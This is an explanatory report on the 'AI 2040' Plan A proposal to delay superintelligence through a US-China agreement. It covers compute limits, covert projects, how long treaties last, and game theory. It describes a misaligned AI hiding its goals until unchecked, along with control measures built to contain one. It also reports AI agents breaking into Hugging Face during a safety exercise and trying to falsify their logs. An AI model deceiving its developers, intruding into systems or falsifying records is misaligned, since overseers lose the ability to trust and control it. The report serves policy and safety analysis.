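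The later sums are harder to interpret because automation has made most goods very cheap and land more expensive. By 2040 every American adult has an income of at least $10 million in 2025 dollars, but that money does not buy what it would today. The amounts have also changed between versions. In July, *Introducing Plan A* gave $25,000 for 2033 and $1.6 million for 2035. People outside the United States receive far less, on average $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035, which the AI Futures Project defends only as a concession to political reality.

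Governments limit economic growth because they fear each other's growth as well as each other's AI. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%. After ten years, the American economy is about nine times larger relative to China's than at the start, and China can no longer defend itself. The parties to the agreement therefore confine AI-run industry to special economic zones, where they can monitor one another, and let the production of robots and chips grow no more than fourfold a year.

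A limit of fourfold growth each year is very loose. It allows a doubling every six months, which is the fastest pace considered earlier for an industrial explosion and would be hard to reach because of construction times. The agreement would slow the spread of robots only if growth would otherwise exceed that pace. If robot factories could only double their output every year, the cap would have no effect.

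Measured by share of work, the economy in the scenario becomes highly automated between 2032 and 2035, at least five years before superintelligence. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, AI and robots do almost everything about two years after superintelligence. If the same lag applied to the race branch of *AI 2040*, they would do almost everything in early 2033. On this rough comparison of two stories, the agreement delays superintelligence by nine or ten years and automation of the economy by perhaps two.

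Critics have attacked the scenario's economics more than any other part of it. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubts that growth of 50% in one year is realistic. He notes that even 50% over five years, or about 8% a year, would be extraordinary for a rich country. Séb Krier, an AI policy researcher whose objections appear in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, thinks the scenario exaggerates how fast AI would spread and transform society, and that explosive growth would not come so soon. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* is closer to the scenario, with a guess of 30–60% growth a year under restrictions weaker than the AI Futures Project wants. At those rates, output would double every one and a half to two and a half years.

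If the critics are right that adoption will be slow, most people could still have jobs when superintelligence arrives after a pause at expert level. AI able to do almost any desk job would exist from 2035, but firms might need another 20 years to put it to use.

### What the extra years are for

The delay is meant to allow time to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals and behaviour match what people want. Kokotajlo thinks a few months would not be enough, mainly because failures can stay hidden. A capable AI with the wrong goals might notice that its developers would object, and behave well until it no longer had to. Developers now find most of their mistakes by releasing an AI and watching what happens, but they could not find such a fault that way.

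He also expects many smaller delays to add up. There may be several new kinds of system between today's AI and superintelligence, each with many training runs, and developers may have to stop and restart more than once. Some precautions will also make training slower. He compares them to the seat belts and airbags that make a safe car cost more than an unsafe one.

Kokotajlo thinks even a decade would probably be too short if humans did all the research themselves. The plan therefore uses the first five years to build AI that can help. He imagines a billion honest AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, and thinks they could plausibly solve the problem in a few years.

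Because people may not be able to trust the AIs doing the research, the plan starts with control, which means preventing an AI from doing harm even if it tries to. The AI works in a data centre whose connections are so slow that copying it out would take decades. Models from other companies and countries monitor it and flag anything suspicious for people to review, while other teams constantly test the defences. Alexander thinks these measures could contain AI at the level of a top human expert but would fail against superintelligence, which is why the halt comes at expert level. Researchers then use the contained AI's work to make its successors trustworthy.

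Hamamoto reports Eli Lifland's comparison of the scenario's plans, which gives a rough idea of how much time this would add between the first Automated Coder and AI that could seize power.

| | Race | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the period | about 1 year | about 6 years |
| Work by safety researchers | 200 researcher-years | 1 million researcher-years |
| Computing for safety research | 500,000 H100-equivalent-years | 100 billion H100-equivalent-years |
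| Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | 25% | 72% |

The period is six times as long under Plan A, but safety researchers do 5,000 times as much work. Most of the gain therefore comes from putting far more people on the problem each year. A delay would achieve much less if companies left their safety teams at today's size. Lifland says he has very little confidence in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than racing.

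Some of the people who worry most about AI oppose this strategy because they think containing AI this capable is too risky, particularly if dozens of companies have to do it without failure year after year. They also doubt that such AI would speed up the decisive parts of alignment research, because today's models are good at tasks that were never the main obstacle. If they are right, it would be better to hold AI at a lower level of capability until 2035.

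### Why the plan does not ask for more

Two of the reasons for stopping at about a decade are that treaties break down and that hidden projects eventually catch up. A third is that technical progress may let AI that now needs a giant data centre run on equipment a university could afford, and inspectors cannot search every university.

How long an agreement can last depends partly on how fast algorithms improve. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train now and algorithms improve 3-fold a year, training it would take two chips in ten years. If the agreement held the improvement to 1.5-fold a year, training it would still take about 1,700. Better chips would lower both numbers. An agreement that slows algorithms can therefore last much longer than one that covers only large data centres.

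Alexander adds a reason to limit the delay that the scenario's main text leaves out. Advanced AI might help prevent other disasters, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, so each year without it adds to the risk that one happens. As alignment improves, the danger from AI falls, and eventually further delay does more harm than good. He thinks this argument alone would allow a somewhat longer delay than the other arguments would, but still decades rather than centuries.

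None of these arguments supports 2040 in particular. The AI Futures Project treats the date as provisional and would recommend going slower or faster if the evidence changed. Its plan allows the pause at expert level to continue as long as alignment remains unsolved. Alexander says that once trustworthy AI has removed most of the risks of waiting, people should wait until 2100 if it takes that long to be sure. The ten years are better read as a guess at how long the work would take than as a fixed treaty term.

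### Shorter and longer delays

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a much shorter delay, of a year or two, in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and governments to cooperate worldwide. Companies can take the first step without a treaty, and Anthropic committed to doing so. But Kokotajlo thinks aligning superintelligence will probably take more than a year, and perhaps more than ten. In his view, Amodei's delay would help only if researchers were already close to a solution.

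The AI Futures Project has begun to look at what the United States could do first. Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee in September that leading companies spend about half of their computing on AI research, and that cutting this to around 10% would slow the race considerably. The cut would reduce research computing to a fifth of its current level. Developers would make up for that in about five to eight months if effective compute grew 10-fold to 33-fold a year, the range that follows from Cunningham and colleagues' figures. The delay would be longer if running fewer experiments also slowed progress in algorithms. Rules that kept the share at 10% would prevent developers from catching up by shifting chips back to research.

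In August the group also suggested allowing companies to automate their research only with models at least nine months old. Companies would then have to wait nine months before using each improvement to produce the next, which would weaken the feedback loop directly. Kokotajlo expects such rules to slow China too, because Chinese developers build largely on American progress. The United States could then invite China to adopt the same rules.

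Other proposals would stop frontier development altogether. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes an international moratorium on developing superintelligence, with no end date, until it can be built safely. The institute accepts that the world would lose some of the benefits of more capable AI and that the United States would give up its lead, but it considers racing more dangerous.

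*AI 2040* includes a similar alternative called Plan S, in which governments ban research into better algorithms and large new training runs, and AI research becomes as taboo as human cloning. Progress slows at least tenfold. The AI Futures Project thinks Plan S might be better than Plan A, but expects the ban to break down within a decade or so and to produce less safety research than Plan A would. *Plan A by AI 2040* doubts that a taboo could slow research that much. It expects a tenfold slowdown to require intrusive surveillance, because the line between permitted and forbidden research would be far less clear than it is for cloning.

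A third approach restricts the supply of computing, whereas Plan A lets it grow. Algorithms would still improve, but more slowly. One commenter on Plan A thinks this restriction alone could, in many cases, delay advanced AI by 15 to 30 years.

That estimate depends on algorithmic progress slowing a great deal. In the earlier illustration, effective compute rises 1,000-fold in 2.8 years without conflict. If governments froze the world's stock of chips and algorithms kept improving 3-fold a year, the same rise would take 6.3 years, a delay of only 3.5 years. For a delay of 15 to 30 years, algorithms would have to improve only about 1.2- to 1.5-fold a year. Such slow progress is conceivable if better algorithms depend on experiments as heavily as in Whitfill and colleagues' model.

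Governments could also shrink the stock of chips by closing chip factories and scrapping their equipment. As old chips wore out, researchers would have less computing power every year, and a delay of decades would become more plausible. This would harm the rest of the economy, which needs chips too.

| Proposal | Mechanism | Required parties | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| American limits on research computing | companies cut the share of computing used for AI research from about half to 10% | United States | about 5–8 months, or more if algorithms slow down |
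| Amodei | outside evaluators, then a coordinated pace | AI companies, later governments worldwide | an extra year or two |
| Plan A | registered chips, public research, a shared ceiling and a halt at expert level | United States and China, then most other countries | 9–10 years for superintelligence, 4–5 for expert-level AI |
| Plan S | ban on research into better algorithms and on large training runs | United States and China, then nearly all countries with AI chips | at least a few years, with progress at a tenth of its former pace |
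| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | moratorium on developing superintelligence | a coalition led by the United States and China | until it can be built safely |
| Limits on computing supply | heavy restrictions on making and selling AI chips | the countries that control the chip supply chain | 15–30 years, in one commenter's estimate |

The longer proposals differ in how they would affect the wider economy. Under Plan S, companies keep their chips but can no longer use them for training, so the computing power available to customers roughly doubles. Firms could keep adopting existing AI, and Kokotajlo expects that even AI frozen at its 2026 level would change the world about as much as the internet did, over 20 years or so. Limits on the supply of chips, by contrast, would slow adoption as well as research, because every additional AI worker needs computing power to run.

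## How long an agreement could hold

An agreement delays advanced AI only while governments keep to it. The deal in *AI 2040* has to last about eleven years, from 2029 until regulators loosen the limits in 2040. The delay would end early if a covert project overtook the public ones, if training took so little compute that inspectors couldn't monitor it, or if one of the governments withdrew.

### How much computing a covert project could have

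*Introducing Plan A* estimates that inspectors could find all but 1.5% of existing chips. In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, however, the covert project has only about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029.

The two figures measure different things. The 1.5% covers all the chips inspectors fail to find, including scrapped chips and those held by private buyers, so no single government would control all of them. Alexander also applies the percentage to each country's own chips, which gives a much smaller number for China. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson puts China's share of the world's computing before the deal at 8%, and 1.5% of that share would be 240,000 H100-equivalents.

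| What the figure counts | H100-equivalents | Share of 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| All chips that inspectors fail to locate | 3 million | 1.5% |
| Chips China could divert, median estimate before detection | 1.5 million | 0.75% |
| Covert project in the scenario | 500,000 | 0.25% |
| 1.5% of China's own chips | 240,000 | 0.12% |

The second row comes from an AI Futures Project passage that a reader quotes in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, a list of open questions by one of the scenario's writers. The project estimates that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing without leaving unambiguous evidence. The 500,000 figure is in the lower part of that range and would be too low if inspectors found few of the diverted chips.

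### Why it would need more than a decade

About half of the world's AI computing in early 2029 goes to AI research, so the covert project has about 1/200 of the computing that open developers had for research when the deal began. In the scenario's race branch, those developers take about a year to get from the first Automated Coder to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the same rule holds in reverse, a project with 1/200 of the computing would take about 40 times as long, or about 40 years.

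The scenario's covert project is faster than that because it can use some of the algorithms that others publish. One reader estimated from the scenario's charts that the project would reach Top-Expert-Dominating AI in about 2043 and superintelligence in 2044, some 14 years after research restarts under the deal. The reader asked how one year of work could take so long when rivals publish their methods. The scenario's writers answered that computing power is the main driver of progress, and that the scenario lets hardware grow while holding algorithms back because algorithms, unlike hardware, leak.

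How long an agreement could hold also depends on when it starts. In the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, one of the writers says covert projects become much more worrying if the deal begins once AI can already automate coding, because a cheater would start with an AI workforce instead of having to build one. Under the AI Futures Project's November forecast, AI would already be able to automate coding in 2029.

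### What happens if algorithms leak

Suppose that every improvement in algorithms reaches the covert project immediately. The project then matches the research capacity that open developers had in early 2029 once algorithms have become 200 times as efficient:

> years needed = log 200 / log (yearly improvement in algorithms)

Chips also wear out, and a covert project may be unable to replace them. The last column assumes that half of them fail every five years.

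| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Years needed if the chips last | Years needed if half fail every 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 13 | 20 |
| 2-fold | 8 | 10 |
| 3-fold | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| 10-fold | 2.3 | 2.4 |

The covert project would still have to get from there to superintelligence, which takes the open developers in the race branch about a year. Even with that extra year, the plan has a margin of a decade only if regulators keep algorithmic progress well below its recent pace, which most estimates put at 3-fold to 10-fold a year. At 3-fold a year, with full leakage, the covert project would catch up in the mid-2030s.

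One critic doubts that regulators could do this. He imagines a new technique that seems to make a model only a little smoother to use. A small agency busy with other complaints takes months to notice that the technique matters, and by then several companies have copied it. He thinks governments could slow algorithmic progress by a factor of two at most. If 3-fold progress took two years instead of one, the covert project would need just under ten years to match the research capacity of early 2029, which is slightly less than the deal has to last.

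Other critics object to the rule that developers must publish their methods. One wants governments to restrict AI research much as they restrict nuclear secrets, with security clearances, penalties for sharing discoveries, and Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories. Another points out that new methods might increase the danger from models that anyone can already download.

According to the scenario, secrecy would have some benefits but would make it harder for the public to judge the risks and the companies' safety cases. It also says that restricting speech is generally bad, though it allows for stricter rules if there is enough political will. Secrecy would keep an extremely efficient algorithm from becoming available to everyone, as it would if published, but would not fully protect against covert projects. If officials from both countries sat in every laboratory,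 the two governments best able to cheat would still learn of the algorithm, and each could run it in secret.

This arithmetic assumes gradual progress. One reader notes that a human brain may perform about a quadrillion operations per second, roughly what a single H100 can do. At that rate, 500,000 hidden chips could run at least half a million brains, if someone discovered how. One reply in the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* is that sudden leaps like this have rarely come from groups with far less computing power than the leaders, and that nobody has explained why the deal would make them more likely. This is a reasonable argument that such a leap is unlikely, but inspectors could do nothing about one if it came.

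### When a training run fits on a small cluster

As training gets cheaper, an agreement eventually becomes harder to maintain, even if nobody hid chips before it was made. How soon this happens depends on chip prices as well as algorithms.

The dangerous model in the earlier example needs 100,000 H100-equivalents to train, which cost $1 billion at the scenario's price of about $10,000 each. The scenario's register stops at about 2,800 H100-equivalents, so inspectors can no longer track the hardware's owner once the training run needs fewer than that. A university department might be able to train the model once the hardware costs $1 million. Except in the first row, the table uses Sytsma's assumption that the price of computing falls by 15% a year.

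| Algorithms | Price of computing | Years until the run needs fewer than 2,800 H100-equivalents | Years until the hardware costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold a year | constant | 9 | 17 |
| 1.5-fold a year | falls 15% a year | 9 | 12 |
| 3-fold a year | falls 15% a year | 3 | 5.5 |
| 10-fold a year | falls 15% a year | 1.6 | 2.8 |

If algorithms improve slowly, the register covers the run for most of the eleven years, but if they improve fast, it fails before the scenario's pause at expert level begins. Governments could lower the threshold and inspect smaller owners, but the number of owners would rise steeply. Alexander thinks some cheap measures could slow this process, but stopping it completely might take authoritarian controls or a general economic slowdown.

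The table may be too pessimistic because some algorithms help only developers with enormous data centres. One reader of the plan guesses that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. In that case, 3-fold annual progress at the frontier might mean only about 1.1-fold for a small cluster, and the $1 million run would be 25 years away. Forethought suggests that regulators could favour algorithms that depend on scale, and that developers could design their chips and software so closely around each other that the software would run badly on other hardware.

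A small cluster is also less dangerous when everyone else has powerful AI. One of the scenario's writers argues that 100,000 hidden chips would give a government little advantage under Plan A, because its rivals would have far more computing power, as well as AI at the level of top experts. Under a long shutdown like Plan S, the same chips could put it years ahead. Rivals' AI offers some protection against a hidden project that produces another expert-level AI, but much less against one that reaches superintelligence.

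### How ready the checks are

Some of the necessary checks require no new technology. Governments already restrict chip sales, and Alexander describes the plan's control over new chips as a tighter version of existing rules. In their summary of Kokotajlo's interview with 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of AI computing is in large data centres that owners could declare.

Inspectors still lack equipment that shows what a data centre is doing without exposing company secrets. In July 2026, Alexander, who had recently recommended grants to organisations working on it, estimated that it would take one or two years. On that schedule, it should be ready between mid-2027 and mid-2028. A deal in 2029 could use it, but an emergency deal in early 2027 would have to rely on cruder rules, such as a complete halt to training.

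Finished equipment would also have to withstand attack. Davidson thinks high reliability will be very hard to achieve if a government can use millions of expert-level AIs to look for flaws, and proposes that AI models worldwide refuse such work. Another critic notes that the plan's target for counting chips is 99.99% confidence that inspectors have verified 99.9% of the computing, but that it has no comparable target for detecting forbidden research sent through permitted channels.

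The checks could improve during the deal. By 2040 in the scenario, reliable lie detectors and better monitoring have convinced each side that the other has no covert project. One of the writers thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that such lie detectors are possible with AI at the level of top experts. If they worked, governments could keep the deal going for longer than the calculations about hidden chips suggest.

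### How long arms control treaties have lasted

Alexander compares the deal to nuclear arms control. START and New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The INF Treaty banned both countries' shorter-range ground-launched missiles. The Iran nuclear deal limited Iran's production of nuclear material in return for relief from sanctions.

| Agreement | In operation | Length | How it ended |
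|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | June 1988 – August 2019 | 31 years | The United States withdrew, accusing Russia of building a banned missile, which Russia denied |
| START | December 1994 – December 2009 | 15 years | It expired on schedule, and New START replaced it 14 months later |
| New START | February 2011 – February 2026 | 15 years | Russia suspended its participation in 2023 amid the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired without a successor |
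| Iran nuclear deal | January 2016 – May 2018 | just over 2 years | The United States withdrew after a change of president |

Three of the four agreements lasted longer than the eleven years that *AI 2040* needs. But a treaty can stop working before it ends. Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, so for its last six years neither side could check the other's weapons on site.

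One of the scenario's writers is more pessimistic than this record would imply. The writer's personal estimate is a 35–40% chance that a deal to slow AI will collapse or lose much of its effect within five years. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the deal would have an even chance of lasting seven or eight years and roughly a 33–40% chance of lasting eleven.

An AI deal would probably be more fragile than START. A few extra missiles would not have let either country defeat the other, but a country that broke an AI deal to build superintelligence might gain that power. Nuclear weapons also changed little while diplomats negotiated over them, whereas AI changes within months, so the parties would have to keep agreeing on new limits. The Iran deal did not survive the first American presidential election after it was signed, and an AI deal would have to survive those of 2032 and 2036.

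Some broader treaties have lasted much longer. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a proposed treaty, cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the bans on biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol against chemicals that damage the ozone layer. All are still in force, the oldest since 1970. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers countries without nuclear weapons access to nuclear power as part of the bargain, much as Plan A offers other countries data centres and a share of the wealth from AI. But the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after joining the ban, so a treaty's survival is weak evidence that its members obeyed it.

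### Unequal growth

Economic growth could give a government a reason to leave even if nobody cheats. The ninefold gap in Alexander's example comes from compounding. If the American economy becomes 2.5 times as large each year and the Chinese economy twice as large, the ratio between them changes over ten years by a factor of

> (2.5 / 2)¹⁰ ≈ 9.3

At today's growth rates, small differences in growth take decades to matter. If one economy grew by 5% a year and another by 2%, the ratio of their sizes would change by a third in ten years. In Alexander's example, the ratio doubles about every three years. A government that expects to fall behind this quickly has a reason to act early, while it can still defend itself.

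The scenario's cap of fourfold yearly growth in robots and chips would not necessarily preserve the balance between two countries, because one might grow more slowly than the cap allows. If one country grew fourfold each year and the other threefold, the ratio between them would shift in the first country's favor by a factor of more than four in five years. A tighter limit that both could reach would do more to preserve the balance, but both would have to give up more growth.

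The deal would also change the balance of power. According to Forethought, the United States starts the scenario with 80% of the world's AI computing and China with 8%. By 2040 their shares are 35% and 20%, and every country can read the same published algorithms. These changes help persuade China to sign, but they also give American politicians a reason to quit while their country is still ahead. Davidson worries that China could win a race if the deal broke down, and would like a version of the plan that preserves more of the current balance.

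### What a collapse would do to the timeline

Davidson's main objection to Plan A is that the stock of computing keeps growing, which would make an eventual intelligence explosion much faster. By his reading of the scenario, computing grows about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast, one that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

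| Deal collapses at the start of | Increase in computing since 2030 | Length of the explosion | Length if a tenth of the work cannot speed up | Delay compared with no deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 5-fold | 4 months | 5 months | about 4 months |
| 2033 | 100-fold | 15 days | 50 days | about 2 years |
| 2040 | 10,000-fold | 14 hours | 37 days | about 9 years |

The fourth column reflects a commenter's objection to *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that more chips cannot speed up an experiment that takes a week to give results. Another commenter adds that language models learn difficult new skills only when developers train the next model, which takes far longer than generating ideas. If even a tenth of the work has to wait for experiments or training, an explosion in 2040 takes over a month, and the extra chips of the late 2030s hardly matter. That explosion would still be about ten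 times as fast as one without the deal.

If the agreement collapsed, it would still have delayed the transition since 2031, and researchers could have used those years to make AI safer. But the final stage would then come almost immediately, and more countries would be able to start it. A government that had stored up banned algorithms could use them all at once.

The AI Futures Project would enforce an agreement by letting each side threaten to destroy the other's computing. Nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China's would be in Canada, within America's. Each side's chips would also stop working unless the other side kept sending encrypted permission. Zvi reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that one critic cannot imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres put there because Canada is an easy target. Zvi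 thinks this would be one of the easier problems to solve if Canada earned enough from the data centres.

Davidson doubts that governments would carry out the threat. They would have to detect a violation and act within days, but the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty in 2014 and took five years to withdraw from it. Nuclear deterrence also discourages attacks, whereas carrying out this threat would require a government to attack, knowing that it would lose its own data centres in return. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval, which would prevent hesitation but could turn a false alarm into a disaster.

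If governments carried out the threat, the race would restart more slowly. Each country would keep chips in storage equal to what it had before the deal, so developers would return to roughly the hardware of 2029 with better algorithms. They might need another year or two to reach superintelligence. To stop a quick recovery, governments would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. A collapse after 2035 could therefore undo the automation of the economy while bringing superintelligence closer.

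Davidson prefers instead to freeze hardware growth first and let algorithms improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if that proved safer, but would find it very hard to scrap data centres that companies had already built. The disadvantage is that better algorithms would help covert projects.

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* calls the criticism constructive. In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, one of the scenario's writers still defends letting computing grow while countries cooperate, provided those countries prepare for a breakdown. *Additional research for Plan A* accepts that a version with limits on computing would address Davidson's concern and be easier to enforce, and asks for someone to work it out in detail.

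A more drastic proposal is to dismantle the chip industry during the deal, including the machines that make advanced chips and the equipment for building those machines. The reader who suggested it thinks countries would need 10 to 20 years after the deal collapsed to rebuild the industry and train advanced AI again, and could use that time to negotiate a new deal. China's experience makes a long recovery plausible. It began work on its own version of the most advanced chip-making machine around 2019, with help from engineers who had worked for the only existing manufacturer, and still reportedly hopes to make working chips with it only by 2028. One of the scenario's writers replied that the proposal might be as good as Plan A or better, even though it would give a covert project a greater advantage.

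## What makes agreement or rivalry more likely

A government will slow its AI developers down only if it expects to be better off that way, which depends partly on what its rival does. In what game theory calls a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by racing whatever the other does, so both race, even though both would prefer that neither did. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too.

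The American and Chinese governments could be in either situation. Which one depends largely on how dangerous they believe advanced AI to be.

### How beliefs about risk change the game

Suppose two countries each value winning a race to advanced AI at 100 and losing it at 20. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so the race is worth 60 on average. If both hold back, each gets 70, because they share the benefits of AI and save the cost of racing. If either country races, people might lose control of AI, an outcome worth 0 to everyone. These values are illustrative.

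The two tables show what each country can expect, with the American result first. In the first table, both governments put the risk of losing control at 10%.

| Risk of 10% | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 70, 70 | 18, 90 |
| United States races | 90, 18 | 54, 54 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, the United States gets a higher payoff by racing, whatever China does. It gets 90 instead of 70 if China holds back, and 54 instead of 18 if China races. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 54 each, although they would get 70 each if both held back.

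In the second table, both governments put the risk at 50%.

| Risk of 50% | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 70, 70 | 10, 50 |
| United States races | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

Racing alone is now worth only 50, so each country prefers to hold back if the other does, which makes this a stag hunt. The change happens at a risk of 30%, where racing alone and mutual restraint are worth the same.

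Beliefs about the prize matter too. If winning were worth 200, a country would be tempted to race alone until the risk reached 65%. If a government thought the danger came from haste, it would expect to take full precautions once its rival had stopped, so racing alone would still look almost safe. It would then be in a prisoner's dilemma even if it thought a race between two countries was very dangerous.

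In a stag hunt, a country that holds back while the other races gets the worst result, so fear of losing control of AI does not guarantee restraint. The greater that fear, the less confident a government needs to be that its rival will also hold back. At a 40% risk of losing control, holding back is the better choice only if the chance that the rival will do the same is at least 71%. The required chance falls to 50% at a risk of 50%, and to 23% at a risk of 70%.

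Countries also deal with each other repeatedly, and fear of later retaliation can make cooperation worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), this requires that the players be patient, that the game have no end, and that everyone be able to see what the others do. A race to superintelligence might not meet the second condition, because a government that expected to win permanently would have little reason to fear retaliation.

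### Fear of losing control

Donald Trump's public statements fit the first table better than the second. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November 2026, he called superintelligence "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that need watching, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He also says that whoever wins in AI wins, which implies a large prize. A president who believed both claims would see little reason to hold back, even if he were sure that China would hold back.

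Xi Jinping talks more about the dangers of AI than Trump does, but his statements do not commit China to going slower. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards during his visit to the White House in September, while Trump resisted curbs. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

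Several prominent Chinese experts oppose a slowdown. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* describes a forum in Hong Kong in early December, shortly after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had again called for caution. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, said development comes first. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, compared AI to civil aviation, which has safety standards and compulsory incident reports but did not have to stop innovating.

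These experts take loss of control seriously. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the forum, said that AI had already begun to improve itself. But he and the others think supervision can contain the danger without slowing progress. Someone with that view could support shared safety standards and still reject a pacing agreement.

Fear can also encourage racing, depending on what people are afraid of. Rendall and colleagues list three dangers of an AI race: a rival could get ahead, the race could lead to war, and people could lose control of AI. The last two give both sides reason to hold back, but a government that worries mostly about falling behind will want to go faster. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in talks with China about AI, argues that Chinese models are dangerous and that the best defence is for American developers to stay ahead.

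### The size of the lead

A long lead gives the leader time to slow down and to recover if the other side cheats on a deal. It also makes a deal less attractive to the leader, who expects to win without one.

Suppose the United States had a 90% chance of winning a race, and the risk of losing control were 10%. With the values used above, racing would be worth about 83 to the United States and 25 to China. China would prefer an equal deal worth 70 to each, but the United States would prefer it only if it put the risk of losing control above 24%. A deal worth 85 to the United States and 55 to China would be better than racing for both, so a large lead does not rule out agreement if the terms favour the leader. China might still refuse a deal that left it permanently in second place.

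A short lead should make an equal deal easier, as long as both sides judge their chances correctly. If each thinks it has a 75% chance of winning, each expects 72 from racing and prefers that to an equal deal, although they cannot both be right. Rendall and colleagues warn of the same mistake about war. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two countries could each believe they would win.

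The current gap between the United States and China may encourage this kind of optimism. According to VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates talks. Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that the United States was ahead and had to stay there.

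### Being able to check

Inspections can make restraint worthwhile even for governments that see little danger in AI. In the first table, a country that cheats gets 90 if nobody notices, but only 54 if the other side notices at once and starts racing too. Cheating is no longer worthwhile when the chance of discovery is above about 56%, though this threshold is higher if discovery comes late.

Dasdan thinks nobody could verify an agreement on AI. Dasdan compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in eight respects and finds AI harder to control in all of them. For example, the same AI serves civilian and military purposes, it has no good substitute, and new developers can enter the field easily. Dasdan also points to the war between Russia and Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks about such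 weapons.

The case is weaker for the most advanced AI, as long as training it requires data centres too large to hide. The drone example concerns countries already at war, which had much less reason to hold back than the United States and China do.

Rendall and colleagues suggest that very capable AI could monitor compliance with arms control agreements and might allow countries to make promises they could not break. But governments would need such tools before the AI that provides them became too dangerous to build.

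The United States and China are not yet at the stage of arguing about inspections. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that even a system for warning each other about accidents would first require each country to make its own companies report them. The two governments would then have to agree on which accidents are serious enough to tell each other about.

### Chips and trade

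Control of the chip supply chain could help the United States and its partners enforce a deal. They could promise China more chips in return for restraint, and stop deliveries if it cheated.

Using the same control to hold China back weakens that control over time. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Chinese companies are already trying to build their own chip supply, although Bessent thinks they are "probably many years behind". Once China can make enough good chips, the United States will have less to offer or withhold, and inspectors will need access to Chinese factories. If Bessent is right about the delay, American leverage will last beyond the dates in the short AI timelines.

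The United States announced its limits on renting chips to Chinese companies on 16 November, three days before the two presidents met in Shenzhen. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although the Commerce Department issued it. The Treasury is now responsible both for talking to China about the risks of AI and for some of the restrictions on Chinese AI companies. That could make it easier to offer looser restrictions in exchange for agreement on AI risks, but there is no sign of such an offer. Bessent expects no change in chip export policy.

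China also has leverage. Its suspension of a ban on exporting critical minerals such as gallium and germanium to the United States was due to expire at the end of November. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the latest chip rules. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero advised Beijing not to reimpose controls on rare earths, because that would destroy the trade truce.

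This mutual dependence gives both governments a reason to avoid open conflict, since each can damage the other's industry. It does less to discourage a race, because a race need not interrupt trade. It can even endanger cooperation on AI if an unrelated trade dispute disrupts the talks. The truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Both countries are also trying to depend less on each other, and if they succeed, a break between them will do less harm to either.

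### Serious incidents

A frightening event can change leaders' beliefs faster than argument can. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed within eight months to set up a direct communications line between their capitals, and within a year they banned most nuclear tests.

AI has had a smaller shock. In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. They also tried to falsify the logs of what they had done. Two months later, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about such incidents. Triolo thinks they would probably use it if an AI agent broke into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks they would concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental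 cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

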